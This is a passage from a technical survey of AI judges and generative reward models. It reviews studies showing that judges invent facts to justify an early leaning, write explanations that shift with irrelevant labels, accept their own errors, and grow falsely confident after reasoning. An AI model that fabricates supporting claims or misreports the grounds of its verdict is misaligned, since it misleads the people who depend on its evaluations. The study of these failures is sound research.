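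Suppose a judge comparing the two Oskvold biographies half-remembers a different Norwegian bridge that opened in 1937. It therefore leans slightly towards answer B, which has the wrong year, and early in the trace it writes that 1937 sounds right. The next sentences have to follow from a text that favours 1937, so the judge is now more likely to write "the ferry stopped running in 1936" than "the ferry stopped running in 1930". It writes the 1936 sentence and adds that the bridge must have replaced the ferry. By the time the judge reaches its verdict, the trace contains a date, a cause and a conclusion that all support B, even though the judge invented the ferry date to match its early leaning.

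The leaning can also come from irrelevant labels rather than memory. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached such labels to answers and then swapped them. Judges consistently favoured answers labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950). They also ranked answers labelled as human first, those labelled as a language model's second, and those of unknown origin last.

Once the judge has argued for a verdict, the verdict looks more certain than it should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how close judges had come to choosing a different verdict, using the probabilities they gave to the possible verdict words. The attempt failed because the judges wrote their reasoning first, and the verdict only repeated the position they had already committed to there. This is a problem for generative reward models that use the probability of the final letter as the score,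 because a 99% probability for B may show only that the reasoning argued for B.

False statements in reasoning traces seem to be common. In *Trustworthy Reasoning*, Jiao, Zhang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to detect factual errors in reasoning steps, and used it to estimate that the steps were about 82% accurate for both Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1. They trained it on traces in which they had swapped one name or place for another, such as the actor Gene Wilder for a nineteenth-century poet, so it may be less reliable on the subtler errors that models make on their own. As described earlier, false statements in a trace are also associated with more wrong answers.

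### Snowballing hallucinations

The best-known early study of this problem, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether a list of flights connected two cities, and the third whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college.

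The models began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT got only 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%, and they followed every wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 wasn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. It also wrote that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked about Hale separately, GPT-4 answered that he had attended Bowdoin, not the University of Pennsylvania.

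The researchers asked the same models about the false supporting claims again in new sessions. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These figures may be a little high, because a model that tends to answer "no" would also do well when every claim is false. But the Hale case shows that a model can contradict a fact it has access to when doing so supports what it has already written.

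Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors. They answered all the senator questions correctly and got at most 10% of the prime numbers and 30% of the flight questions wrong. A judge that reasons before its verdict therefore has an advantage over one that explains itself afterwards. But a model can still commit to a mistake while reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed a flight that didn't exist in step 3 and built on it in step 4. When GPT-4 still got a question wrong after reasoning, about 95% of its responses contained claims it could separately recognise as false. Making the sampling more random didn't help.

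These models are old, and the researchers chose the questions because the models couldn't answer them in a single forward pass. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current judges err, but the mechanism still applies to them.

### Explanations that change when the evidence doesn't

An explanation that reports the real grounds for a judge's verdict shouldn't change when only an irrelevant detail changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by having five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels.

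| Condition | Labels shown to the judge |
| --- | --- |
| Blind | None |
| Truth | One summary labelled as a language model's, the other as an older extraction program's |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels first, then the original ones |

The researchers also compared three ways of asking for a verdict. The baseline prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third method, Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes that quoted the document or the summaries. The judge could not change the notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them alone.

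In the Reveal-After condition, judges using the baseline prompt reversed their verdicts 76–85% of the time when the labels changed. The rate was barely lower with the structured prompt, at 76–82%, but fell to 5–22% with locked notes. Some of the reversals may have happened because the researchers asked a second time. The locked notes also led judges to declare many more ties, which left fewer preferences for the labels to influence. In the Blind condition, judges with locked notes called 82–94% of the near-identical pairs a tie, compared with almost none under the baseline prompt.

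The explanations changed even when the verdicts stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations in the Blind and labelled conditions, on a scale where 0 means identical. These numbers are hard to take literally, because two texts with no measured similarity would score only 0.5 on that scale. Their measure of whether the wording leaned towards the label is easier to interpret. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned that way, as did 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but the figure was no more than about 10% for the other three models.

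Structured reasoning increased the bias toward longer text. When the researchers padded one of the summaries with redundant text, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 4–11 percentage points with the baseline prompt and by 9–14 points with the structured one. With locked notes it rose by 2 points at most. A judge that has to comment on completeness can count the padding as extra detail and give that as a plausible reason for preferring the longer text.

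The baseline prompt requires the verdict first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. For judges that reason first, it is less clear from the experiment whether the explanation produces the verdict or is written to fit it. The researchers changed the labels and measured the effect on both verdict and explanation, but they didn't edit an explanation to see whether the verdict would change. Both may be true, since an early leaning can shape the reasoning trace, and the trace can then make that leaning much harder to reverse.

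Locked notes would also work differently for an ungrounded judge. The judges in this study could quote the document, but a judge working from memory could lock only what it recalled or invented. It would still have to write down the ferry date before stating a preference, which might remove some of the pressure to choose a convenient date, though nobody has tested this on facts judged from memory. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

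### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdict with a bad argument. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and GLM-4 write news stories that contained errors, then extracted 1,337 claims from the stories. Both models checked every claim from memory and gave a reason for each verdict, and people checked the verdicts and the reasons.

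One false claim quoted the tennis player Naomi Osaka after she had supposedly won the 2024 Australian Open. The model correctly called the claim false, but it argued that Osaka wouldn't be talking about a recent victory in July because the tournament takes place in January. The claim was actually false because she hadn't won. In another case, the model wrongly accepted a claim that the International Chopin Piano Competition took place in Warsaw on 25 October 2021. Its argument repeated the claim almost word for word and added that the competition had started on that date.

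When the models gave a correct verdict and a reason, the reason was wrong 2–11% of the time, depending on which model wrote the claims and which checked them. Of the 84 correct verdicts with wrong reasons, 81 were about false claims. About 9% of the correct verdicts on false claims had a wrong reason, compared with less than 1% on true claims. This makes sense, because a judge can reject a false claim by objecting to any part of it. If answer B says that Oskvold's bridge opened in 1937, a judge may reject it on the mistaken grounds that she trained in Copenhagen.

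The verdict's accuracy therefore overstates how much such a judge knows. A judge that rejects false claims for invented reasons will also reject true claims when the same reasons apply to them. In a comparison of the two biographies, a false belief about where Oskvold trained would count equally against both, so it wouldn't help the judge choose between them.

### Reasoning that comes with the answer

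The second failure can occur even when the judge writes nothing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) studied how seeing the reasoning of the model that wrote an answer affects a judge's assessment of that answer. They used 500 questions from each of two factual benchmarks, Natural Questions (which needs one fact per question) and HotpotQA (which needs several), and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH500. Four models (three sizes of Qwen3, and DeepSeek-V3.1) wrote the answers, and ten models judged them, first seeing only the answer and then seeing the reasoning too.

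The judges had no reference answer. They had to reply with only "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so they wrote no reasoning of their own. "Uncertain" could therefore mean either mild doubt or confidence that the answer was wrong.

Tu and colleagues use three main measures. The pass rate is the share of answers the judge accepts. Alignment is the share of verdicts that match the truth. They define overconfidence as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, but they report it as a share of all answers. The table shows results for answers written by Qwen3-8B, first for the answer alone and then with reasoning.

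| Benchmark | Judge | Pass rate | Alignment | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (23.2% of answers correct) | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% to 88.0% | 58.2% to 33.2% | 38.2% to 65.8% |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2% to 63.6% | 79.4% to 52.8% | 14.8% to 43.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 44.0% to 41.2% | 74.0% to 74.0% | 23.4% to 22.0% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% to 35.4% | 63.4% to 76.2% | 34.6% to 18.0% |
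| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% to 18.8% | 75.8% to 84.0% | 22.0% to 5.8% |
| GSM8K (94.0% correct) | Qwen3-8B | 74.0% to 99.0% | 75.2% to 94.6% | 2.4% to 5.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 92.6% to 94.4% | 91.0% to 92.4% | 3.8% to 4.0% |

On Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B much worse at judging answers. In 34% of all cases, it changed from doubting a wrong answer to accepting it. The other six judges that the researchers class as weak also accepted more answers and became less accurate. One of them, GLM-4-Z1-32B, had been the most accurate of all ten judges when they saw only the answers.

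One question asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns" was. Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel, but the correct answer was Lisa Stelly. In its reasoning, it first put the song on the wrong album, then described Kessel as a fan of the band who had taken part in the shoot. These sentences were consistent with each other, so a judge that didn't know the answer couldn't have caught the error by looking for contradictions.

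### Why the mathematics results look better

On GSM8K, the same judge's alignment rose by 19 points when it saw the reasoning, but almost all of this gain comes from the high share of correct answers. Only 30 of the 500 answers were wrong, so a judge that accepted every answer would score 94.0%. Qwen3-8B scored 94.6% with the reasoning in view, a difference of three answers. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers when it saw the answers alone and 26 when it also saw the reasoning.

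Tu and colleagues also made a set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers from MATH500. When the judges saw the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's alignment on this set fell from 67.9% to 57.9%, Qwen3-14B's from 80.0% to 56.4%, and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%. Of the six judges, only Llama-3.1-8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%. With 140 items, chance could explain differences of a few points, but not the large falls for the two Qwen3 judges. The reasoning seems to have made these two more willing to accept answers in general, in mathematics as well as on facts.

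The share of correct answers also affects how good the strong judges look on Natural Questions, but in the other direction. More than three-quarters of the answers there were wrong, so any judge that became more sceptical would gain alignment. Converting the reported figures into separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers makes the judges' performance clearer. The last column shows what alignment would be if half the answers were right and these acceptance rates stayed the same.

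| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Alignment on a balanced set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% to 86% | 84% to 96% | 67% to 55% |
| GPT-4o | 30% to 29% | 89% to 83% | 79% to 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% to 23% | 91% to 75% | 73% to 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% to 8% | 91% to 56% | 81% to 74% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 8 points of alignment in the original test, but it also stopped accepting more than a third of the right answers it had accepted before. On a balanced set it would have lost about 7 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 got slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It rejected many more wrong answers when shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning for them, which suggests that strong judges can sometimes use a bad argument as evidence against its conclusion. That evidence is limited, because a model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

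### Better-written reasoning fools stronger judges

The strong judges lost this advantage when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. It got 46.4% of the Natural Questions items right. GPT-4o judged 88.0% of the answers correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 90.0% correctly when they saw only the answers. These figures fell to 51.6% and 55.8% when the judges also saw DeepSeek's reasoning. The share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 17% to about 87%.

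The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. If so, a judge's resistance to wrong answers depends on how capable it is relative to the model it is judging. Claude may have found it easier to tell that something was wrong from Qwen3-8B's clumsy reasoning than from DeepSeek's more polished reasoning. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use a judge on models as capable as itself.

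Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to find out what the judges responded to. One sentence, for example, said how many days the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. In one version, all four sentences were true but irrelevant. In others, they made some of the sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same. The table gives pass rates on Natural Questions with the sentences at the start of the reasoning.

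| Judge | Reasoning unchanged | Four true sentences added | One of the four false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Most of the drop came from adding the true sentences. Making one of them false had little further effect, and making more false had no consistent effect. The judges therefore reacted mainly to the break in the flow of the text. Sentences added at the end of the reasoning usually had less effect. GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of the answers when the four true sentences came last.

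A lower pass rate in this test doesn't mean better judging. 44.8% of the answers were correct, so DeepSeek-V3.1, which accepted only 1%, rejected nearly all the correct ones because of an irrelevant remark about the Earth's orbit. The inserted errors also contradicted well-known facts and had no connection to the question, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would notice a false statement that supports the answer, like the wrong album in the Green Day example. A fact-checking judge most needs to catch that kind of error.

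### Does a model accept its own mistakes?

A developer may use the same model to write answers and to judge them. The model may then accept its own errors, as with GPT-4o's labels in RewardBench 2. In Yao and colleagues' news study, GPT-4o and GLM-4 each misjudged claims from their own stories more often than claims from the other's. The difference was clear for GPT-4o (4.7% against 1.4%) and small for GLM-4. The stories differed, though, so the claims may not have been equally difficult.

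In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured agreement between a model's two roles more systematically. They asked ten models to produce something with a particular property, such as an example of a concept or a deliberately incomplete explanation, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. The tests covered 491 concepts. The models' answers often contradicted their own output. Gemini 2.5, for instance, gave an example from football and listed its attributes, then answered that the example did not have all of them.

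After controlling for scores on a standard medical test, the researchers found that more consistent models more often repeated mistakes from a set of medical errors that doctors had confirmed. In their statistical model, a rise of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The finding is about differences between only ten models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently weren't the ones where it made more mistakes. The researchers also didn't follow individual errors from writing to judging, so the study doesn't directly show that a model approves its own false statements. A model that tends to say yes will also look consistent, and the researchers say more work is needed to separate this habit from real consistency. Their definition of a concept also excludes one-off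 facts, such as the year a bridge opened. The study is still a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own writing as evidence that the writing is true.

### Why voting doesn't remove shared errors

If one trace can go wrong, an obvious remedy is to sample several and take the majority verdict. Whether this works depends on how often each trace is right. If a single trace gives the right verdict on a particular claim with probability $p$, and the traces are sampled independently, the majority of five is right with probability

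$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

This comes to 94% when $p$ is 80% and 6% when $p$ is 20%. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict even more likely, so it removes occasional errors but makes habitual ones nearly certain. If the judge's weights associate Oskvold with 1937, most traces will reach 1937, perhaps with a different invented ferry date each time. These arguments all come from the same false association, so they aren't independent support, though they may look like it.

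Suppose $p$, the chance that a single trace judges a claim correctly, is 80% for nine claims in ten and 20% for the rest. A single trace is then right 74% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right about 85% of the time. More votes would raise the accuracy towards a limit of 90%, because on the remaining tenth of claims about 80% of traces would agree on the wrong verdict.

Yao and colleagues tested voting on their news claims by comparing a single verdict, generated with as little randomness as possible, with the majority of five more random ones. With voting, the number of wrong verdicts rose in all four pairings of writer and checker, from 69 to 97 in total. The added randomness may have caused some of these errors, but voting didn't remove the errors already present in the single verdicts.

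Even different models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

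Kohli found much the same on pairs of answers from RewardBench, and chain-of-thought prompting didn't solve the problem. These tests didn't measure recall, and they compared different models. Several traces from one judge share weights as well as input, so their errors are probably even more closely related.

### Using the trace to find errors

A written trace is more useful to a human reviewer than a bare score because it contains claims the reviewer can check. If a scalar reward model prefers the biography with 1937, the reviewer learns only that it scored higher. A generative judge might write that the ferry stopped running in 1936, which the reviewer can look up. The people who checked the news claims could identify 84 correct verdicts with wrong reasons only because the models had written the reasons down.

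A reviewer who reads the trace without checking it may be worse off than one who sees no trace, since a fluent argument can persuade people too. Jiao and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes morphine is a remedy for vomiting in a one-year-old and calculates a dose by body weight. Morphine doesn't treat vomiting in children and can suppress an infant's breathing. The reviewer has to check the choice of drug, but the professional-looking calculation draws attention away from it.

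A program could do some of this checking without a person. Before the verdict, it could query the judge in a new session about each fact in the trace, as Zhang and colleagues did with their models' false claims. This might catch cases like John P. Hale's college, where the model's weights contained the fact but its output contradicted it. It wouldn't help with the ferry date if the judge's weights don't contain that date.

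## When should a judge abstain or look the fact up?

If a judge's weights don't contain the year the Tresvik bridge opened, the judge can abstain (decline to give a verdict) or look the year up. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, $c$ for a search and $a$ for abstaining. The judge would be right with probability $p$ from memory and with probability $q$ after a search.

| Choice | Expected cost |
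| --- | --- |
| Give a verdict from memory | $1-p$ |
| Search, then give a verdict | $c + (1-q)$ |
| Abstain | $a$ |

If the penalty is 0.05 for searching and 0.2 for abstaining, and $q$ is 90%, the expected loss from searching is 0.15. The judge should then trust its memory only when $p$ is above 85%. If the fact is so obscure that $q$ is only 70%, the expected loss from searching is 0.35, and the judge should abstain whenever $p$ is below 80%.

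The rule is only useful if the judge can estimate $p$ accurately. A judge that is right 60% of the time but estimates $p$ at 95% will skip the searches it needs most.

### Does a judge know when it doesn't know?

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $n$ verdicts into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

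$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in group $b$, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its ECE is 10 points.

A judge's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which claims to look up. For example, a judge that is right on 60% of claims and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for every claim. ROC-AUC measures how well a method's scores separate false claims from true ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, so it is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one.

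Badshah and colleagues cite Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) for the encouraging early finding that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers are often well calibrated. But that study predates models that write long reasoning traces, and a model's internal probability isn't the same as the number it writes when asked how sure it is.

The confidence that models state varies too little with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on estimates that had to be correct within a given number of years. With a 20-year margin, they reported 80.5% confidence but had a 92.0% chance of being right. As the margin narrowed and the task got harder, overconfidence increased. A judge with this habit would look up too many easy facts and too few obscure ones.

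### Does reasoning make confidence more reliable?

In the same paper, stated confidence correlated more strongly with the chance of being right in reasoning models than in other models. Reasoning models also gave finer estimates, with 61.1% of their numbers being multiples of 5%, compared with 91.4% for the others. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models, and it isn't specific to recalled facts.

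Two studies found that more reasoning made calibration worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every reasoning depth. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because all of these answers were wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so the models became more confident in their mistakes. The selection leaves out questions where longer reasoning led to a correct answer and higher confidence was justified.

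Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models assess how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets consistently made them more overconfident. With search, accuracy was 89.3%. Search may sometimes have found a report that stated the experts' confidence outright, which would make the task much easier, but finding such a source is also the reason to look a fact up.

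On factual questions, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a reasoning model was overconfident when it stated its confidence as a number. In one example it reported 90 for a wrong answer. The paper cites Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer much better than whether the answer is right. A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activations, was far better calibrated than the stated numbers. It was applied at the point where the reasoning trace ended and the answer began. So even after the model had reasoned its way to an answer, its internal state held information about how likely that answer was to be wrong.

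This evidence gives some reason not to rely on a judge's stated confidence after it has reasoned about a fact, though most of it comes from models answering questions. Asking for the judge's confidence before it reasons may help. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence before thinking, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. If a judge's confidence in the 1937 date jumps from 55% to 95% after it has written about a ferry, a program could respond by checking the claim about the ferry.

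### Reading the doubt inside the model

If the internal signals are better than the written ones, a checker could use them directly. Vazhentsev and colleagues built a method called INTRA that does this. The model reads a claim once and writes nothing. At each layer $l$, the network holds a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}_l(y_i)$ for each token $y_i$ of the claim. INTRA first combines these into a weighted average for the whole claim:

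$$\mathbf{h}_l(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\,\mathbf{h}_l(y_i)$$

The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from training, so INTRA can give more weight to an informative token, such as the year in a claim about a bridge. A linear classifier then turns each layer's average into a probability $p_l$ that the claim is true. Finally, INTRA puts the probabilities from the middle third of the layers on a common scale, using a function $q$, and adds them up with trained weights $\beta_l$ and a constant $b$:

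$$\text{INTRA}(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_l \beta_l\,q(p_l) + b$$

The researchers used only middle layers because the first and last ones carry less information about truth. They trained the method on claims from PopQA and tested it on nine sets of claims, eight of them from other sources. The table shows average ROC-AUC over the nine sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
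| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the claim's wording | 70.9% | 69.0% | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| Asking the model to reason and give a score | 74.7% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| INTRA | 77.7% | 72.8% | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| Asking the model, with search results | 77.7% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

INTRA scored slightly higher than asking the model to reason step by step, by 3 points for Llama and less than 1 for the other two models, and it needed only one forward pass. On Phi-4-mini, two simpler classifiers scored above 73%, so INTRA isn't the best choice for every model. Vazhentsev and colleagues always told the model to reason when they asked it for a score, so the results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

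Asking worked best for the rarest subjects, though INTRA was ahead at every level of popularity. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning recovers more rare facts than famous ones. Judging by the probability of the wording failed on the rarest subjects, probably because a sentence about an unknown person gets a low probability whether or not it is true. Outside English, asking led to refusals or similar behaviour in up to 58% of requests.

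Search results helped more than INTRA on average, but INTRA took about a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0% without any search, so its much larger store of facts helped more than search results helped the small models.

### A verdict, a search, a second verdict

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the 2026 paper by Badshah and colleagues, turns uncertainty into a procedure:

1. The judge reads a question and an answer, replies "True" or "False", and then explains. A program takes the probability $p$ the judge gave to "True" and calculates the entropy, $U = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is 0.69 when $p$ is 50% and 0.06 when $p$ is 99%.
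2. If the entropy is no higher than a first threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise, the program searches the web with the original question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The judge gives a second verdict.
4. If the entropy of the second verdict is no higher than a second threshold, that verdict stands.
5. Otherwise, the judge abstains and the program flags the item for a person.

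The verdict comes before the explanation, so its probability can still reflect doubt that a long reasoning trace might hide.

The researchers set the thresholds using 1,000 items with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, they counted the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. A low error count could be luck, so they calculated an upper limit on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard technique for counts of this kind. They then picked the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping this limit at or below a target $\alpha$. If $R$ is the true error rate among accepted verdicts, the aim is

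$$\Pr(R \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta$$

They set $\delta$ to 5%, so the method should exceed the target for at most one calibration set in twenty.

To meet a strict error target, a judge must make almost no errors in the verdicts it accepts. If it makes none in $m$ accepted verdicts, the upper limit on its error rate is $1-0.05^{1/m}$, which falls below 10% at 29 verdicts and below 5% at 59. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with a 5% target, it accepted practically no verdicts on three of the four question sets, even with search, because its most confident verdicts still included too many errors.

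### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that new items are drawn independently from the same source as the calibration items. If the judge, the answering model or the task changes, the thresholds need to be recalibrated. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over accepted verdicts. A judge could meet a 20% error target overall while getting half of its accepted verdicts on obscure engineers wrong.

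The proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues searched for the best pair on the calibration data. They tested a correction for this search. For Qwen3-8B and a 20% error target, it cut the share of accepted verdicts from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. It made little difference on TriviaQA and none on PopQA. The researchers consider the correction far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same items. In their tests, the uncorrected thresholds kept average error at or below the target.

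Search results also change over time. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, fewer than half of the pages in the combined top-three lists appeared in both the old and new results. The quality of the evidence changed much less, and the old thresholds still kept errors below the target.

The share of verdicts a judge can accept also depends on how the answers are labeled. A small language model labeled each answer by whether it matched the reference answer, so "error" here means disagreement with that label. When exact text matching replaced the model, a Qwen3-14B judge with a 15% error target went from accepting 56% of its verdicts on Natural Questions to accepting none.

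### Memory, search and both together

The table shows how well Qwen3-8B judged its own answers. The first two columns of figures give the error rate when the judge has to decide every item. The last three use a 20% error target, and coverage is the share of items the judge decides.

| Questions | Errors from memory | Errors with search | Coverage from memory | Coverage, combined | Errors, combined |
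| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 29% | 16% | 59% | 100% | 16% |
| Natural Questions | 46% | 21% | 7% | 82% | 18% |
| PopQA | 56% | 12% | 3% | 100% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 42% | 24% | 5% | 74% | 18% |

On PopQA, the judge did worse than chance when it relied on memory. It was grading its own answers, so the same false information that led to an error may also have led it to accept that error. The other three judges had error rates between 32% and 53% on the same answers.

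Giving judges search results reduced errors in every setting tested. For example, a Qwen3-14B judge accepted "Steve Carell" as the voice of the surfer Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this a well-documented fact. It rejected the answer after seeing search results that named Johnny Depp.

The combined method made about as many errors as a judge that always searched, except where it abstained. The paper doesn't report coverage for a judge that always searches and can abstain, so it is unclear whether consulting memory first improves the verdicts. It does reduce the number of searches. With a 20% target, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of TriviaQA items from memory, though the smallest judge settled only 9%. In the earlier example of a training run with a million claims to check, a 45% reduction would leave 550,000 searches, or more if the claims were obscure.

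A control experiment makes the evidence's contribution less clear. The researchers gave the judge the prompt for search results but left the results blank. On HotpotQA, coverage rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with the results included. On TriviaQA, it rose from 59% to 83%. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gains to the evidence, but on HotpotQA the new prompt alone accounted for 52 of the 69 points gained. The prompt may have made the judge less willing to accept doubtful answers. They didn't report this control for PopQA, where search reduced errors most.

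Asking the judge to check its own verdict, without new evidence or the new prompt, hardly helped. Coverage on HotpotQA rose from 5% to 7%. Training an add-on to predict the judge's errors gave a better measure of uncertainty, and raised coverage on HotpotQA with a 10% target from 4% to 44%. The verdicts and search results were the same, so the gain came from better identifying which verdicts to trust.

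### Should an unsure judge reason or search?

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, use uncertainty to decide when a generative reward model should reason. The model first produces $M$ quick answers with different sampling settings. The program calculates the share that agree with the most common answer:

$$\text{Consensus}(x) = \frac{\max_y \text{Count}(y)}{M}$$

If at least 80% agree on an answer, the program returns it. Otherwise, the model writes several reasoning traces, and a small scoring model picks the best one. About 58% of the benchmark items needed no long reasoning by this test.

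This makes sense for a calculation. If ten quick attempts at a sum give four different totals, working through it slowly will probably help. But ten quick verdicts on the Oskvold biographies could also split evenly because the ferry's opening year wasn't in the judge's training data, and more reasoning can't supply it. The judge would make up several dates, and the scoring model might pick the most convincing one. The judge's confidence in its guess might also rise, so that a confidence threshold would no longer send the claim to search.

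The best response depends on which of the four states the fact is in.

| State of the fact | Quick verdicts | Best next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accessible | Mostly agree, and are right | Accept the verdict |
| Latent | Often split | Reason, then search if still unsure |
| Derivable | Often split | Reason |
| Absent | Split, or agree on the same wrong guess | Search or abstain |

The judge can't directly tell whether a fact is latent or absent. One possible test is to compare the supporting facts across traces. If five traces give five different dates for the last ferry, the judge probably invented them. If all five give the same date, the judge may have recalled it. But as with voting, agreement can also come from a false association, so under Xue and colleagues' rule the judge can accept a confident error without reasoning or searching.

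### Checking only where two answers differ

A judge that compares answers doesn't need to check every claim. The two Oskvold biographies differ only in the opening year, so one search is enough. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built this idea into a system called RewardAgent. It starts with a score from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model. When the user's request calls for it, a language model also runs a factuality check:

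1. It lists the main factual differences between the two answers.
2. It writes questions that would settle them.
3. It collects evidence, either from Google or from its own memory.
4. It uses the evidence to score both answers for accuracy, and the system adds each score to ArmoRM's.

To measure what the check adds, one experiment replaced it with a single direct score from the same language model. The experiment used the chat part of RM-Bench, which tests for subtle factual errors, and the knowledge questions from JudgeBench.

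| Language model | Benchmark | Direct score | Factuality check, from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | 54.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 52.9% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench | 51.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench | 51.6% | 52.9% |

These gains of up to 19 points came without any search. In its default form, RewardAgent takes its "evidence" from the model's memory, so the check is a structured way to reason. Writing a specific question may help the model recall the fact, much as writing down related facts helped models recall more in earlier tests. The check may also keep style from distracting the model. ArmoRM alone scored 76.7% on the normal version of RM-Bench but 34.6% on the hard version, well below chance, which suggests that something other than accuracy led it to prefer the wrong answers.

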